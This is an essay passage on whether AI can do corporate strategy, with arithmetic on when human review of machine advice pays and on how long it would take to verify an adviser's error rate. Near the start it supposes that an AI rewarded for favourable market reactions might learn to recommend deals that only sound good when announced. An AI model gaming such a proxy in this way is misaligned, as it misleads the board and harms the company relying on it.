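They also mention Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. One study in the special issue found that machine-learning models predicted the stock market's reaction to acquisitions better than human decision-makers did. That reaction is convenient to measure because it arrives within days, but it reflects what investors expect rather than how the merger turns out. If a board rewarded an AI for favourable market reactions, the AI might learn to recommend deals that sound good when they are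 announced.

### Can strategy be made verifiable?

*Can AI Do Strategy? A Dialogue and Debate* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026) presents conflicting answers from seven researchers. Csaszar thinks AI can do strategy if researchers find ways to score strategic decisions so that it can learn from the scores. He imagines a system of AI agents rather than a chief executive asking an LLM what to do next. One agent would propose a plan, another would attack it, and others would play the competitors and customers, while the system compared millions of alternatives. Chess programs became very strong in a similar way, by combining a rough evaluation of each position with an enormous search.

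A chess program also receives the result of each game. To replace that signal, Csaszar proposes forecasting tests, ratings by experts who compare AI plans with human ones, and tests of the qualities a board would look for in a chief executive, such as knowledge and attitude to risk. The Kickstarter contest was a forecasting test.

All three measure something close to strategic success, but not success itself, and a large search makes that gap more dangerous. Suppose 1,000 companies are each for sale at exactly what they are worth, and an LLM's valuations are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of €20 million. The company that looks best will seem underpriced by about €65 million, entirely because of valuation error. That error grows as the search includes more companies. A chess program with a bad evaluation soon loses games, but an acquirer may not discover a bad valuation for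 years.

Felin answers no. He asks readers to imagine an LLM trained on everything scientists had written by 1633, which would have called Galileo's theory wrong. Researchers in Zurich have since trained LLMs only on texts written before cutoff dates ranging from 1913 to 1946. Felin says, without giving figures, that these models can repeat the beliefs of their time but can't reason usefully about the future. His thought experiment is also weaker than it seems, because most educated people in 1633 would have called Galileo's theory wrong too.

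His evidence from investors is stronger. Bonelli (2025) found that venture capitalists who adopted machine-learning tools put more money into start-ups that resembled past successes. They got better at predicting ordinary results but were less likely to back the unusual companies that became huge. Gius (2025) found that disagreement among judges was the best predictor of a start-up's success, so averaging opinions could remove the most promising ideas. Venture capitalists can accept many failures if one investment returns a hundred times its cost, but a manufacturer buying one competitor for €200 million can't, so it may reasonably prefer the familiar choice.

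Lakhani objects to comparing AI with an ideal strategist, because real experts make many mistakes. In one study, experienced dentists missed about 49% of cavities and saw cavities in about 31% of the cases without one. The objection is fair, but researchers can't yet count strategists' mistakes the way they counted the dentists'.

Evans criticises AI systems for delivering a single polished recommendation. In his team's experiments, people who received one felt confident but were poor at judging whether new information was true. They did better when AIs with opposing biases argued in front of them. He reports no figures in the essay, but a board could easily copy the idea by asking a second LLM for the best case against the purchase. Chatterji and colleagues also include a warning from Hullman that LLMs are surprisingly poor at noticing missing information, so two LLMs arguing over the same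 documents might both overlook the pension deficit.

### When does review pay?

Whether a person should check a machine's advice depends on how many mistakes she catches and how much good advice she spoils. Review pays when

*e* · *r* · *L* − (1 − *e*) · *f* · *F* > *c*

Here *e* is the machine's error rate, *r* is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and *L* is the loss from an error. The reviewer also overturns a share *f* of the correct advice, which costs *F* each time, and each review costs *c*. The figures below are illustrative.

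Suppose *L* and *F* are both €1 million, the machine is wrong 5% of the time, and the reviewer overturns 2% of its correct advice.

| Share of errors caught | Saved per decision | Lost per decision | Result before the cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | €10,000 | €19,000 | €9,000 loss |
| 70% | €35,000 | €19,000 | €16,000 gain |

The machine gives 19 pieces of good advice for every bad one, so if the reviewer overturns 2% of the good advice, she has to catch 38% of the errors to break even. If the machine's error rate falls to 1% and she still overturns 2% of the good advice, review loses money even if she catches every mistake.

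If one in 10,000 of the market maker's orders has a wrong price that costs €50, a perfect reviewer would save half a cent per order. If she earns €60 an hour and takes two seconds per order, each check costs over three cents, not counting the trades lost by waiting. An automatic price check costs almost nothing, and if it blocks a good order, the program can send another.

For loans, take the 2,000 applicants the software refused in the earlier example, of whom 1,600 (80%) would have repaid. Refusing an applicant who would have repaid costs the lender €1,000 in profit, and approving one who would not costs €5,000. If an employee reviews the refusals and approves 30% of those who would have repaid and 10% of the rest, the lender gains an average of €140 per file, far more than ten minutes of her time costs. If she approves 20% of both groups, the lender loses an average of €40 per file.

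A mistaken acquisition might cost the pump manufacturer €60 million, and turning down a good one might cost €40 million in lost profit. Suppose the directors catch 20% of the LLM's mistakes, reject 5% of its good advice, and spend €500,000 on the review. On average, the review then gains the company about €300,000 if the LLM is wrong 20% of the time, but loses it €1.1 million if the LLM is wrong 10% of the time. Nobody knows which error rate is closer to the truth, or what share of mistakes the directors would catch.

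The formula treats two losses of €30 million as equal to one of €60 million, although the larger one might bankrupt the company. It also assumes the reviewer can only accept or reject a recommendation, but directors who find that the LLM used the wrong price comparison can offer €140 million instead of €200 million, which is worth much more than a veto.

### How long would proof take?

The board could use the formula properly if it knew the LLM's error rate. The test used for the trading program at the start required a result two standard deviations away from luck. By that test, telling a success rate of 50% from one of 50% plus *d* takes about 1/*d*² independent cases. Detecting an edge of one percentage point takes 10,000 cases, or about a day's trades, and detecting an edge of ten points takes 100.

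A lender needs fewer cases than the formula gives, because default rates near 5% vary less by chance than rates near 50%. About 1,900 loans are enough to tell a 5% default rate from a 6% one. The lender in the example makes that many loans in three months, though it then has to wait for borrowers to repay or default.

A company that makes two acquisitions a year would need fifty years to reach 100 deals. Even then, an adviser with a true success rate of 60% would pass this test only about half the time. An 80% chance of passing would require about twice as many deals.

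Csaszar's programme aims to shorten this wait. A company could score 20 forecasts for each deal instead of one verdict, such as the savings on steel, the number of customers who leave and the date when the factories share parts. Two deals a year would then give 40 results. But forecasts about the same merger tend to fail together. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3 (another invented figure), 20 forecasts give about as much information as three independent ones. Collecting the equivalent of 100 independent forecasts would then take around 17 years instead of fifty, which is still too slow for a board that votes next month.

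Pooling deals from hundreds of companies would be much faster, and it would show whether an LLM's advice works on average. Felin would reply that a strategy is valuable because it suits one particular company, and he is right that an average can't settle the pump manufacturer's decision. But the pooled record would still be far better than none, just as a surgeon's past results matter even to a patient unlike the previous ones.

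### Accuracy or authority?

If the line is based on accuracy, each decision goes to whoever makes it best, whether that is a person, a machine or the two together. The line then moves as accuracy changes. In the illustration, the reviewer went from useful to harmful when the machine's error rate fell from 5% to 1%. Someone who wants a person to approve acquisitions only because LLMs are unreliable should be willing to drop the requirement once the models prove reliable.

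If the line is based on authority, people set the goals and decide which risks to take, because they have to live with the results. That line need not move when forecasts improve. In the same debate, Sako separates whether AI performs well enough to do strategy from whether we want it to, though she doubts many people would find AI doing strategy morally repugnant.

The best argument against drawing the line by accuracy is that nobody can measure accuracy until somebody has chosen a goal. An AI that is right 95% of the time about which purchase will raise the share price within a year is of little use to a family that wants to own an independent pump company in thirty years. The essay by Csaszar, Lee and colleagues also describes theoretical work by Neshenko and Ryall on what happens when AI systems compete at strategy. If the systems get very good at improving existing businesses, people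 may lose the incentive to invent new ones, even though each decision looked accurate when the AI made it.

The strongest objection to drawing the line by authority concerns who bears the consequences. Directors have the authority, but employees and pensioners carry much of the risk, and directors are rarely penalised for an honest mistake. Suppose it were established that 60% of acquisitions chosen by AI succeed, compared with 50% of those chosen by boards. Over 100 deals, leaving the choice to boards would mean ten more failed mergers, and most of the people who lost their jobs would have had no vote on the deals. Defenders of human authority can reply that boards could still set the goals and let AI choose which companies to buy.

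That reply assumes people know their goals before they see the plan. Hullman argues that companies refine their goals while they work on a strategy, and this seems right. The directors might tell an AI agent to make the company the market leader without risking more than €50 million. If its plan closes the factory in a town where nearly everyone works for the company, the directors may discover a goal they had never written down. They can act on it only if the agent has to show them the plan before signing anything.
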